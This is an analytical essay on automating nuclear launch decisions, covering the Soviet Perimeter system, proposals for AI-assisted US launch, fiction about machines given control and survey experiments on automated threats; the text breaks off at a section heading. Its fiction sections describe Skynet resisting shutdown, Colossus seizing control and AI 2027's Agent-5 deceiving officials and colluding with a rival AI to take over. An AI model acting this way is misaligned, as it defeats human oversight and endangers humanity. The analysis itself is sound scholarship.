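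At a 1972 exercise, Soviet leaders heard that an American strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button, and checked with his defence minister that it was only an exercise. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page on the American journalist David Hoffman's website, traces Soviet leaders' fear of dying within minutes to Brezhnev's time.

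American policy gave Soviet leaders further reason for distrust. Press accounts of a directive President Carter signed in 1980 described plans for early strikes on Soviet leaders and command posts. From late 1983 the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on defence industry, reasoned that these missiles could not reach most Soviet silos, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. The missiles probably made Perimeter seem more urgent, but they cannot have been the original reason for it, since *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) dates its design to the 1970s.

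### From activation to launch

Perimeter is inactive in peacetime, but in a crisis the supreme commander can activate it at the first signs of an attack, before anything has exploded. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, supposes that the leader would authorise retaliation in advance at about the same time as sending the preliminary command. Neither step launches anything, so a leader could take both on evidence too weak to justify firing.

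Sensors then monitor the country's territory for nuclear explosions. *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), a summary of an interview with Kataev, lists detectors for flashes, seismic shocks, radiation and changes in air density. Using several kinds of sensor protects against false alarms from events such as earthquakes, which shake the ground but produce no flash or radiation.

The equipment also checks whether it still has contact with the leadership. If it does, people in Moscow decide what to do. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports that if contact is lost, launch authority passes at once to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command. Daily Kos (2009) describes three or four officers in a concrete globe deep underground. Their checklist covers whether the leaders have switched the system on, whether all communication with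 the Kremlin and the commanders has been lost, and whether there is seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes.

If all three answers are yes, the crew may launch the command rockets. These carry radio transmitters and fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes that unlock the weapons. Missiles in silos can respond without any action by their local crews, who may be dead. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal too. The United States also had command rockets from the 1960s, but Perimeter differed in passing authority to a bunker crew when sensor readings and the loss of telephone contact suggested that all their superiors had died.

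### Who makes the final decision

Writers disagree about whether Perimeter is automatic, partly because they use the word for two steps: deciding to retaliate, and firing each missile after someone has decided to. Blair wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads "automatically" if the top commanders were dead. The evidence included a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Such a test can show that the Soviets could relay a launch order by rocket, but not whether an officer or a computer would have launched the rocket in a war. The Independent reported in 1993 that other specialists found Blair's account unlikely but by no means impossible.

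In an online discussion below *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006), Podvig objected that a later article by Blair conflated the two steps. He said that missiles could launch without local crews, but that this had little to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. The 2001 chapter draws heavily on Blair's own 1995 book, and in it a person at a command post gives the order.

Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel and Thompson's main source, described a system with duty officers. When Thompson asked what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." That answer makes sense only if the officer has a choice. Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand* also describes duty officers, but later writers cite different parts of it. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, cites it for three officers waiting underground, while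 Lowther and McGiffin quote its description of a system that became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership gave the order.

The best evidence for an automatic trigger comes from former Soviet officials. Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, told the American researcher John Hines in December 1992 that a system was in place to launch all remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button. He said leaders would turn it on only in a crisis. In Kataev's similar account, the sensors launch the command rockets once the leaders lift a block.

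Nine months later the missile engineer Viktor Surikov gave Hines a different account, published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. The head of his institute and the party secretary for military industry approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger "was never realized". If Surikov is right, Korobushin had helped to stop the automatic system that he later described as working. Hines's team wrote up both interviews from notes, so neither is a transcript. Surikov seems more reliable on this point, because engineers seldom claim falsely that their own work was rejected.

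A 1985 document supports him. Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained in an internal paper that officials had neglected a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". Leaders would activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Belyakov is unlikely to have asked for such a system if the armed forces already had one. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that Soviet command never operated this way.

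Soviet officials were willing to automate other steps. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, recounts that the designers of the warning satellites first planned a visual channel for an operator to help judge whether missiles were coming, but later removed it. They argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, while operators had less training and might be swayed by emotion. Operators could still argue that an automatic warning was wrong and should not be passed on.

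Under the original plan, once the leaders had activated Perimeter, it would fire the command rockets unless it received an order to stop within a set time. This would have let the leaders cancel the launch after a false alarm. But the 2001 chapter reports that planners objected to an automatic launch because the stop order might not work. Leaders would have had to send it through the same communications that Perimeter's designers expected an attack to destroy.

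The bunker crew solved that problem, at least formally, by putting a person back in the loop, but Podvig says that the crew's degree of autonomy is unknown. Thompson points out that soldiers learn to follow checklists, and that an officer who had lost contact with everyone else would have little information to justify refusing.

Even less is known about the system today. According to Ryabikhin, the Russian defence ministry says the system was introduced in 1986, and the commander of the rocket forces, Sergei Karakaev, confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* carries a November 2018 news agency report in which Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said Perimeter had been modernised. Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed claims that artificial intelligence now runs its central component. None of these statements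 shows whether a person still makes the final decision.

### The argument that guaranteed retaliation buys time

Yarynich and another of Thompson's sources, Zheleznyakov, argued that Perimeter made war less likely because it restrained the Soviet leadership. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". A leader who receives a doubtful warning may fear being killed before retaliating. If retaliation will happen even if the leader is killed, the leader can wait to see whether the warning is real.

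The more likely retaliation is to survive an attack, the surer leaders need to be that a warning is real before launching makes sense. Let p be the chance that the warning is real, and r the chance that retaliation will still happen if the leaders wait. Let C be the harm, as the leaders see it, of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and R the harm of failing to answer a real attack. Launching at once has an expected harm of (1 − p)C, and waiting has an expected harm of p(1 − r)R, so waiting is better as long as p is below C/(C + (1 − r)R). Suppose the leaders consider the two harms equal. If they think retaliation has only a 10% chance of surviving an attack, waiting is better until they are about 53% sure that the warning is real. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90%, the threshold rises to about 91%.

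The result depends on what the leaders believe about r, and some Soviet insiders had little confidence in it. Surikov told Hines that truly knowledgeable officials doubted that Soviet missiles and communications could survive an attack, and that the basic Soviet plan was therefore to strike first. Podvig rejects the claim about striking first, and Korobushin denied it. But Surikov had more than 30 years' experience with missile systems, which lends weight to his doubts about survival. Yesin's 2018 interview also suggests doubt about relying on retaliation. He said that Perimeter was working and had been improved, but that if the United States put missiles in Europe, Russia would have to abandon its doctrine of retaliation and adopt pre-emption.

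Even with Perimeter, the Soviet Union kept preparing for a fast launch. Podvig describes how, from the early 1980s, it worked towards launching while an attack was still under way. Kataev said the leadership could also fire the command rockets from the centre if it detected an attack and had no time for normal procedures. The same equipment could therefore help a leader to wait or to launch faster. Perimeter came into service after the tense autumn of 1983, and there is no documented crisis in which a Soviet leader held back because of it.

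The benefit of waiting has to be weighed against the chance that Perimeter itself causes a war. RAND, an American research organisation, treats a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Requiring both explosions and a loss of contact looks very safe if the two errors are independent. Suppose that, each time leaders activate the system, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors wrongly report an attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the lines fail for a harmless reason. If the errors are independent, both would happen in one in a million activations. But if one in ten of the events that fool the sensors also cuts the lines, the chance of both is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

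A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or one stray missile, would set off every sensor and silence the leadership even though no large attack was coming. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have assumed a single explosion was a mistake and chosen not to respond. If the explosion killed them, they could not make that choice, and an automatic system would have needed a rule for it. A bunker crew might at least notice that nothing else had been hit. Leaders also tend to activate such a system in a crisis, when ordinary fighting or sabotage may already be cutting communications.

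Secrecy also weakened Perimeter as a deterrent, because an American president who did not know about the system might have attempted decapitation in the belief that it would prevent retaliation. Thompson suggests that Soviet officials kept quiet partly out of habit and partly because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system. Thompson also suggests that the Soviets built Perimeter to deter themselves, so only their own leaders needed to know about it. The argument that Perimeter gave Soviet leaders more time therefore holds despite the secrecy, but the secrecy gave up the commitment that Belyakov wanted. Podvig doubts that Washington would have believed a Soviet explanation of the system, since it met the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first with considerable scepticism.

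### Lowther and McGiffin's American version

In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American system as the last of four ways to deal with shorter warning times. The United States could instead build more survivable forces, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or station missiles close to its rivals so that they faced the same short warning and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin saw drawbacks in all three alternatives.

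Perimeter determined only whether to send the launch order, whereas the system Lowther and McGiffin proposed would also choose among the president's pre-approved responses. They were less committed to it than their article's title suggests. They wrote that which option the country chose was "not our primary concern", and conceded that artificial intelligence might ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree".

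Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarised the idea as giving artificial intelligence control of the launch button. In the most detailed reply, *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien (2019) argued that the new Russian weapons did not reduce warning time as much as Lowther and McGiffin thought. Over a long distance, the Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives a president more time, although its target is harder to predict. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not the headquarters of the nuclear forces in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast do endanger Washington, but they have done so for decades. Automation would do little about them, because software cannot respond quickly to a missile that the sensors have not detected.

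O'Brien also worried about the data. Before a war, an enemy has a strong reason to feed false information to American sensors. Once fighting starts, it may destroy the satellites and communication links the software depends on. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, but a Go player always knows where the pieces are. O'Brien asked how a system tolerant enough to ignore missing or strange data would do better than the people it replaced.

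O'Brien accepted some uses of artificial intelligence. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the two sets of photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis, and software might have done so in time. For the launch decision, O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, an aircraft for the president that can refuel in flight, or sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government is gone. Such a letter also sets the response before an attack, but the officer who opens it can still look for signs that the government survives.

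The American government also kept the decision with people. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Lowther and McGiffin described their proposal in more detail in 2024. Soon after an election, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During a real attack, the software in manual mode would show the president the response chosen for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a scenario and authorise the response itself. To reduce errors, several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

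This safeguard would catch a mistake in one algorithm, but not false data that reached all of them, which was the problem in the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. Lowther and McGiffin would therefore keep the existing rule that satellites and radars must both detect an attack. The algorithms are also most likely to disagree about unclear cases, so a person would have to take over the hardest decisions with less time left to make them.

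They maintain that the design does not let artificial intelligence make the decisions, because the president has chosen the responses. But even if the president has approved a response to a massive attack, software in automatic mode would decide whether the signals on a particular night indicated one. Only manual mode, which leaves this judgement with people, could fit the 2022 policy.

Lowther and McGiffin suggest that in a crisis the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, to encourage restraint. Belyakov had proposed almost the same thing in 1985. Soviet leaders, who had much more reason to fear decapitation than to doubt American missiles, rejected the idea.

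## Fictional machines that were given control

Belyakov's idea of an automatic machine that the enemy knows about was already 25 years old in 1985. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, described such a machine in 1960 to argue against it, and Stanley Kubrick made a film about one four years later. Screenwriters have to give their characters a reason to hand over control, and several of these reasons resemble the pressures on real governments, though films are not evidence of how governments behave.

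### Kahn's Doomsday Machine and *Dr. Strangelove*

*Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) reprints the original passage from Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War*. Kahn imagines a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function is to destroy all human life. Its American owners bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the United States, the computer sets off the device. Kahn wrote that, apart from the risk of coding errors, this would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent to a direct attack, since a Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would kill the whole Soviet population.

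Kahn then extended the idea to lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine, so the two codes would be incompatible.

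According to the Hudson Institute, the research organisation Kahn founded, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. His main objection to the Doomsday Machine was that nobody could control it. It gave deterrence the best chance of working, but a failure would kill too many people, too automatically. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary deterrence leaves a 1% chance each year of a war that kills 100 million people, and that the machine has a 0.1% chance each year of going off and killing everyone, which in 1960 meant about three billion people. The machine would then raise expected deaths from one million a year to three million, even though disaster would be ten times less likely.

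Kahn thought most leaders would rather come close to surrender, or run a large risk of surprise attack, than buy such a device. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005), a review of a Kahn biography, explains that his real target was massive retaliation, the American threat to answer aggression with an all-out nuclear attack, because anyone who truly believed in that policy ought to have wanted the machine. Kubrick met Kahn and took the machine, along with some lines word for word, from Kahn's book.

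In *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a mad American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that a nuclear explosion there will trigger a doomsday device that nobody can switch off. *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie* (Lindley, 2009), a political scientist's teaching guide, quotes the characters' reasons for the device. Strangelove, the president's adviser, makes the commitment argument that a threat of national suicide is hard to believe, but an automatic process that "rules out human meddling" makes it convincing. The ambassador says that the device cost a small fraction of a year's defence spending, and that the Soviets had learned the Americans were working on one and feared a "doomsday gap". Lindley points out that this fear of a gap, which is the parity argument, fits badly here because a second machine that destroys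 the world adds nothing to the first.

Like Perimeter, the device fails as a commitment because it is secret. The Soviet premier switches it on before telling anyone about it.

The film also shows control being delegated to people. Under "Plan R", a lower-ranking commander may order nuclear retaliation if an attack has disrupted the chain of command, much as Eisenhower's instructions allowed. The mad general uses the plan to start a war. His bombers' radios accept only messages with the right code, a sensible protection against false orders. Lindley notes that each measure seems reasonable alone, but together they make the general's order almost impossible to reverse.

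In *Dr. Strangelove*, an officer eventually works out the recall code, and 30 of the 34 bombers turn back. The Soviets believe they have shot down the other four, but one is only damaged and has lost its radio. The American president tells the Soviet premier the plane's target, but a fuel leak forces the crew to choose a nearer one, and their bomb sets off the doomsday machine. The two governments by then trust each other enough to share attack plans, but their cooperation cannot stop the machine because it responds only to explosions.

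This accident would not have triggered Kahn's version, which had a threshold of five bombs. But an enemy facing that threshold might conclude that it could safely use four. Lindley concedes that it may be unfair to condemn the machine for a single error. The film also assumes that a government would build one. Kahn doubted this, and the evidence supports him more than the film, since Soviet leaders apparently refused even an automatic trigger for ordinary missiles.

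### Officers who will not turn their keys

*WarGames* (1983) begins with distrust of subordinates. The US Air Force secretly tests its missile crews with launch orders that they believe are real, and 22% of the crews fail to launch, according to Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007). An engineer named McKittrick, whose advice IT Brew quotes as "Get the men out of the loop", persuades the government to replace the crews with a computer called WOPR, despite a general's objection.

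McKittrick's figure is a weak argument for automation. If 22% of the crews controlling 1,000 missiles refused to launch, about 780 missiles would still be fired, which is more than enough to deter an attack. The refusals would also provide little safety, because just as many missiles would be fired on a mistaken order. Launch crews cannot see the warning data, so they have little basis to tell a justified order from a mistaken one. In the real false alarms, the human judgement that mattered came earlier, from officers who compared the warning with other evidence.

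Later in *WarGames*, a teenage hacker, David Lightman, connects to WOPR by telephone and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer's simulated Soviet attack appears on NORAD's screens, much as a test simulation did in November 1979. The general delays retaliation until bases that should have been destroyed answer the telephone. WOPR then locks out the staff and searches for the launch codes to finish the game.

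WOPR is dangerous because it pursues the task its designers gave it and does not distinguish a simulated war from a real one. It doesn't need to hate people or become self-aware. The ending is harder to believe. After playing noughts and crosses against itself and simulating many nuclear wars, WOPR concludes that the only way to win is not to play. A program would reach that conclusion only if its designers had told it to count mutual destruction as a failure. If they had scored it on surviving missiles instead, the same practice might have led it to strike first.

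In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the film's co-writer Lawrence Lasker recalls meeting General James Hartinger on a tour of NORAD. Hartinger complained that the Pentagon wanted to "get humans out of the loop so we can move faster", and added that he slept well knowing that he was in charge. Lasker was speaking decades later, but his account suggests that the real pressure to automate at NORAD came from a desire for speed, whereas in the film humans are replaced because crews disobey orders.

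### Colossus and Skynet

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, opens with a scientist named Charles Forbin switching on a defence computer called Colossus and sealing it inside a mountain. The American president then announces that Colossus has been responsible for the country's defence since 3 a.m. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Overview — Colossus* (2019) reproduces the speech. The president says that Colossus can detect a coming attack and "act immediately, for it controls its own weapons". He says more about its judgement than its speed, claiming that it can absorb more knowledge than any genius and feels no fear or hatred. He also assures his audience that it cannot act unless there is a threat, but he does not mention that Colossus will decide what counts as a threat.

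Within minutes Colossus detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. The governments agree, but become alarmed at how quickly the machines are developing together and cut the link. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country. The Americans restore their side of the link, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for the United States. The Soviets do not restore theirs, and the missile fired at their country kills hundreds of thousands of people. The two governments now have a reason to work together, but their attempts to regain control of the missiles fail.

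The film is strongest when it shows why attempts to regain control of Colossus fail. The computer is inside a mountain sealed against Soviet saboteurs, and the same defenses keep out its American engineers. Colossus also gets people to work for it. After it merges with Guardian, its Soviet counterpart, Russian agents kill Guardian's designer on the merged computer's orders, and Forbin's staff build the cameras and voice it uses to supervise them.

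In its final broadcast, the computer says that "the object in constructing me was to prevent war" and that it has done so. It predicts that people will come to defend it out of self-interest as it ends famine and disease. It also argues that obeying a machine hurts human pride less than obeying "others of your species", which could appeal to two nations that fear each other more than they fear the computer.

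Much of the plot depends on things the film never explains. Colossus receives full control in one night, with no period in which officers compare its advice with their own. It then "develops ambitions of its own", as SF Encyclopedia puts it. Enemies built the two computers to fight each other, but the computers merge almost at once and never come into conflict.

*The Terminator* (1984) gives even less of a reason for the handover. A soldier from the future says that people connected a defence computer to everything and trusted it to run it all, and that it decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. *Terminator 2* (1991) explains how the handover happened. Computers from one company fly American bombers without crews, with a perfect record. Congress then funds Skynet, and the armed forces remove human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet becomes self-aware 25 days later. When its operators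 try to switch it off, it fires missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian response to kill its enemies in the United States.

None of the four pressures clearly drives this handover. People trust Skynet because similar computers flew aircraft well, although a good flying record is little evidence of how a system will run a nuclear war. Distrust between Russia and the United States matters only at the end, when Skynet can kill most of humanity without an army of robots because the two countries already have missiles ready to retaliate against each other. Skynet's sudden self-awareness adds drama but explains little, since a computer with no inner life could also resist being switched off if its designers had told it to keep the defence system running at all costs.

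### Machines that both sides accept

In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a group of planets has already given robots the job of keeping the peace, and apparently it works. Klaatu, a visitor from another planet, lands in Washington with a robot named Gort. In his closing speech, which IMDb reproduces, he says the planets built the robots and gave them "absolute power over us" in matters of aggression. Nobody can revoke this power. The robots act automatically at the first sign of violence, so the planets no longer need armies.

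The robots act as arbiters between the planets, and their role shows why the parties might want an arbiter they cannot dismiss. If any planet could recall the robots, its neighbours would have to keep weapons in case it did. Klaatu compares the robots to a police force, but citizens can replace their police and change the laws. He does not say who defined aggression, or how a robot would treat a planet that strikes first because it expects an attack. In Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar, a machine that detected only who fired first might identify either man as the aggressor.

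Earth also gets a much worse bargain than the planets that created the robots. A stronger power gives its people an ultimatum to join or face obliteration if they carry their violence into space. And the robots are less independent than Klaatu claims. University notes on *The Day the Earth Stood Still* describe how Gort kills two guards and then obeys a woman who speaks the right words. Anyone who knows such words keeps some of the power that the planets supposedly gave up. In the 1940 story behind the film, the robot replies "I am the master" when the human character assumes that it is the visitor's servant, as Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *“The Day the Earth Stood Still” (1951)* (2021) recounts.

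*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, also leads to a shared machine in the "race" ending, one of its two endings. An American company called OpenBrain is a few months ahead of its Chinese rival. OpenBrain's oversight committee gives its newest AI, Agent-5, more autonomy to beat China. The Chinese leader, who fears both American power and AI itself, offers large concessions in return for a pause. The American president refuses because the United States is winning.

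Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and the commanders overcome their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop. In Beijing, Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States. Meanwhile, the rival AIs have agreed to support each other against the humans. Parity drives the arms race, but the AIs also supply the evidence for the fear, which benefits them.

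In this ending, the two countries agree in 2029 to end the build-up. The central term of the agreement, suggested by the AIs, is that each country will replace its own AI with a shared successor, Consensus-1, meant to help both nations flourish. The AIs of both countries design it together, and international monitors watch as the Americans replace the chips that ran Agent-5. But Consensus-1 inherits the goals of the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

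The safeguards address each government's suspicion that the other country has rigged the successor. They fail because the two AIs could have rigged it together, and neither government can tell, since only the AIs understand the design well enough to check.

*AI 2027* describes a gradual loss of control, whereas *Colossus* has a single moment of handover. In mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for important decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations, so they are in control only formally. The scenario puts people's last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, a month of great optimism in which nobody notices that the chance has passed.

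The story assumes that Agent-5 can hide its aims from every test, persuade almost everyone who matters, and reach a dependable bargain with a rival AI. These are large assumptions, and although the scenario gives reasons for each, the ending needs all of them to be true. *AI 2027* does not present the story as a certainty. A note to it gives median timelines from 2028 to 2035 and expresses the hope that the events will not happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group behind the scenario proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

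### Effects on policy and opinion

*WarGames* had an unusually direct effect on government. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. Four days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". The reviews that followed led to a White House directive in September 1984, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) also credits the film with inspiring a review.

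The film led Reagan to ask about a danger that specialists already knew about. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, told MEL Magazine that Willis Ware, a computer scientist who advised the screenwriters, had been warning the Pentagon about intruders for years. The directive also continued programmes begun under an earlier presidential order.

The resulting policy directive addressed hacking, and its public text, from which censors removed at least one paragraph, does not mention automated launch. The directive warned that foreign intelligence services, terrorists and criminals could break into government computers, and it gave the director of the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting them. David Scott Lewis, the hacker who partly inspired Lightman, told MEL Magazine that the government put more humans in the loop after Reagan saw the film, but the directive does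 not support this. Congress showed clips from *WarGames* at hearings on the first federal anti-hacking laws, and later limited the National Security Agency's role in civilian computer security. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, denies that films changed the president's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union.

Fiction seems to have less influence on the general public. In Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked half the respondents which science-fiction films and series they had seen, and then asked about autonomous weapons. The other half answered the questions in the reverse order. They also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

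People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they answered the film questions first. This order effect suggests that remembering the stories influenced their answers. But the experiment could not control how much science fiction people had watched in their lives, so the general link between viewing and opposition may partly reflect the kind of person who enjoys science fiction. Few respondents mentioned films when they explained their fears in their own words, and they mostly gave moral and practical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill.

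In Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that public support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. A government that persuades its citizens that a rival has left it no choice may therefore overcome some of their opposition, whatever films they have seen.

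## Experiments on why leaders might automate nuclear launch

No government has openly threatened a rival with nuclear weapons that a computer would launch, so there is no historical evidence on whether such a threat would work, and researchers have turned to experiments. In some, they ask participants whether they would back down if they faced an automated threat. In others, they put participants in charge of an invented country's nuclear weapons during a crisis and record whether they give up control over launching them.

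### The game of chicken

The game of chicken shows why giving up control might help a government get its way. Two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves first loses. Both would rather lose than crash, so neither can easily persuade the other that they will keep going. Schelling described one driver making a drastic commitment by throwing the steering wheel out of the car. That driver can no longer swerve, and if the other driver saw it happen, they know that only they can prevent a crash.

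A government that threatens a nuclear-armed rival may not be believed, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of disaster instead, which is easier to believe than a threat to cause one deliberately. He imagined two climbers roped together on a mountain. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives in, the threat is hard to believe because both would die. But if that climber moves closer to the edge, a slip could kill them both, and the other may give in to end the danger.

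Even a small risk of nuclear attack can be enough to make the target of a threat give way. Let S be what the target would lose by giving way, D the damage from a nuclear attack, and p the chance that an attack will follow if the target refuses. The target loses pD on average if it refuses and S if it gives way, so it should give way when pD is greater than S, or equivalently when p is greater than S/D. If the damage would be 20 times what is at stake, the target should give way when the chance of an attack is above 5%.

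The target of a nuclear threat might put the chance that the leader will carry it out below 5%, because the leader has so much to lose. Delegating the launch to a machine could raise that estimate, as Dr. Strangelove argues in Kubrick's film, because a computer doesn't take the consequences of firing into account unless it is programmed to. Leaders can also commit themselves by making a threat in public, so that backing down would embarrass them, or by giving launch authority to junior officers. But in both cases a person must still choose to fire. Automation removes more of that choice, although people have to build the machine and switch it on, and they may keep a way to stop it.

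Errors by the machine endanger both sides, and they also weaken the threat, because a risk the target faces whatever it does gives it no reason to obey. Suppose there is a chance e that the machine will launch even if the target gives way. The target's expected loss from giving way is then S + eD, so it should give way only if (p − e)D is greater than S. If the damage is 20 times the stake, refusing must raise the chance of attack by more than five percentage points. A machine that would launch 10% of the time after a refusal and 7% of the time after the target gave way would be very dangerous, but the difference of three points would be too small to justify giving way.

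The rival may also automate its threat. If both governments do so, neither can choose to back down, even though each was relying on the other to do that to prevent a nuclear war.

### A survey about an invasion of Estonia

For *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom to test whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. All three used the same scenario, set in 2030. The war between Russia and Ukraine ended five years earlier, and Vladimir Putin is still in power. Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to defend.

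Every participant began with a story in which Putin made an ambiguous threat. He warned NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or use strike aircraft against them. In the story, Russia's radars and satellites could detect either action. Putin did not mention nuclear weapons, but the story included a reminder that Russia had a large stockpile of them.

Participants then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had used missiles or strike aircraft. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, an artificial intelligence system would launch a weapon if Russia's warning systems detected either action, and a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies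 confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on.

After each version, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. Schwartz and Horowitz used this estimate to measure the threat's credibility. They measured its effectiveness by asking how strongly participants supported or opposed crossing the line.

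In a September 2023 survey of 800 British citizens, about half read each explicit version. Mentioning nuclear weapons had a clear effect, whoever controlled the launch. After the ambiguous threat, 35% of participants thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%.

Automation made the threat stronger still. Participants who read the automated version estimated the chance of nuclear use to be 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read the human-controlled version. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20%, compared with 10.9%).

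Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. They made participants more fearful of it, more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not significantly strengthen any of these reactions. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a leader might gain from a threat immediately, while the target's extra military spending would take years to have an effect.

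The wording of the 2023 survey may have exaggerated the effect of automation. The survey told participants that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide, but a real system might well have an override. In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 citizens and removed the statements about who would make the final decision. Participants again found the automated threat more credible, but it no longer made them significantly more opposed to crossing the line. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report that automation raised credibility by over 13 points among more than 1,000 citizens. That figure probably comes from the 2024 survey, in which case the softer wording did not weaken the effect on credibility.

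In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz used the polling company YouGov to put the softer wording to 117 members of Parliament, whose party balance was close to that of the House of Commons. Because there were so few participants, they had each MP read both explicit versions, in random order, to compare each MP's answers directly.

| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous threat | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated launch |
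|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effectiveness of the threat (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of nuclear use by accident | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that automation made MPs find the threat more credible by only 0.56 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But it made the threat more effective, by 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. When they counted only whether an MP supported crossing the line, support was about 9 percentage points lower under the automated threat than under the human-controlled one (equivalent to about ten of the 117 MPs), and 13.3 points lower than under the ambiguous threat.

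With the softer wording, automation made the threat more credible to the public and more effective with MPs, but the other effect was not significant in either group. Only the 2023 survey, which used stronger wording, found both effects in the same group. Together, the three surveys are fair evidence that automation makes people more wary of a nuclear threat, but weaker evidence that it does so by convincing them that a launch is more likely.

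### Why MPs yielded to a threat they found no more credible

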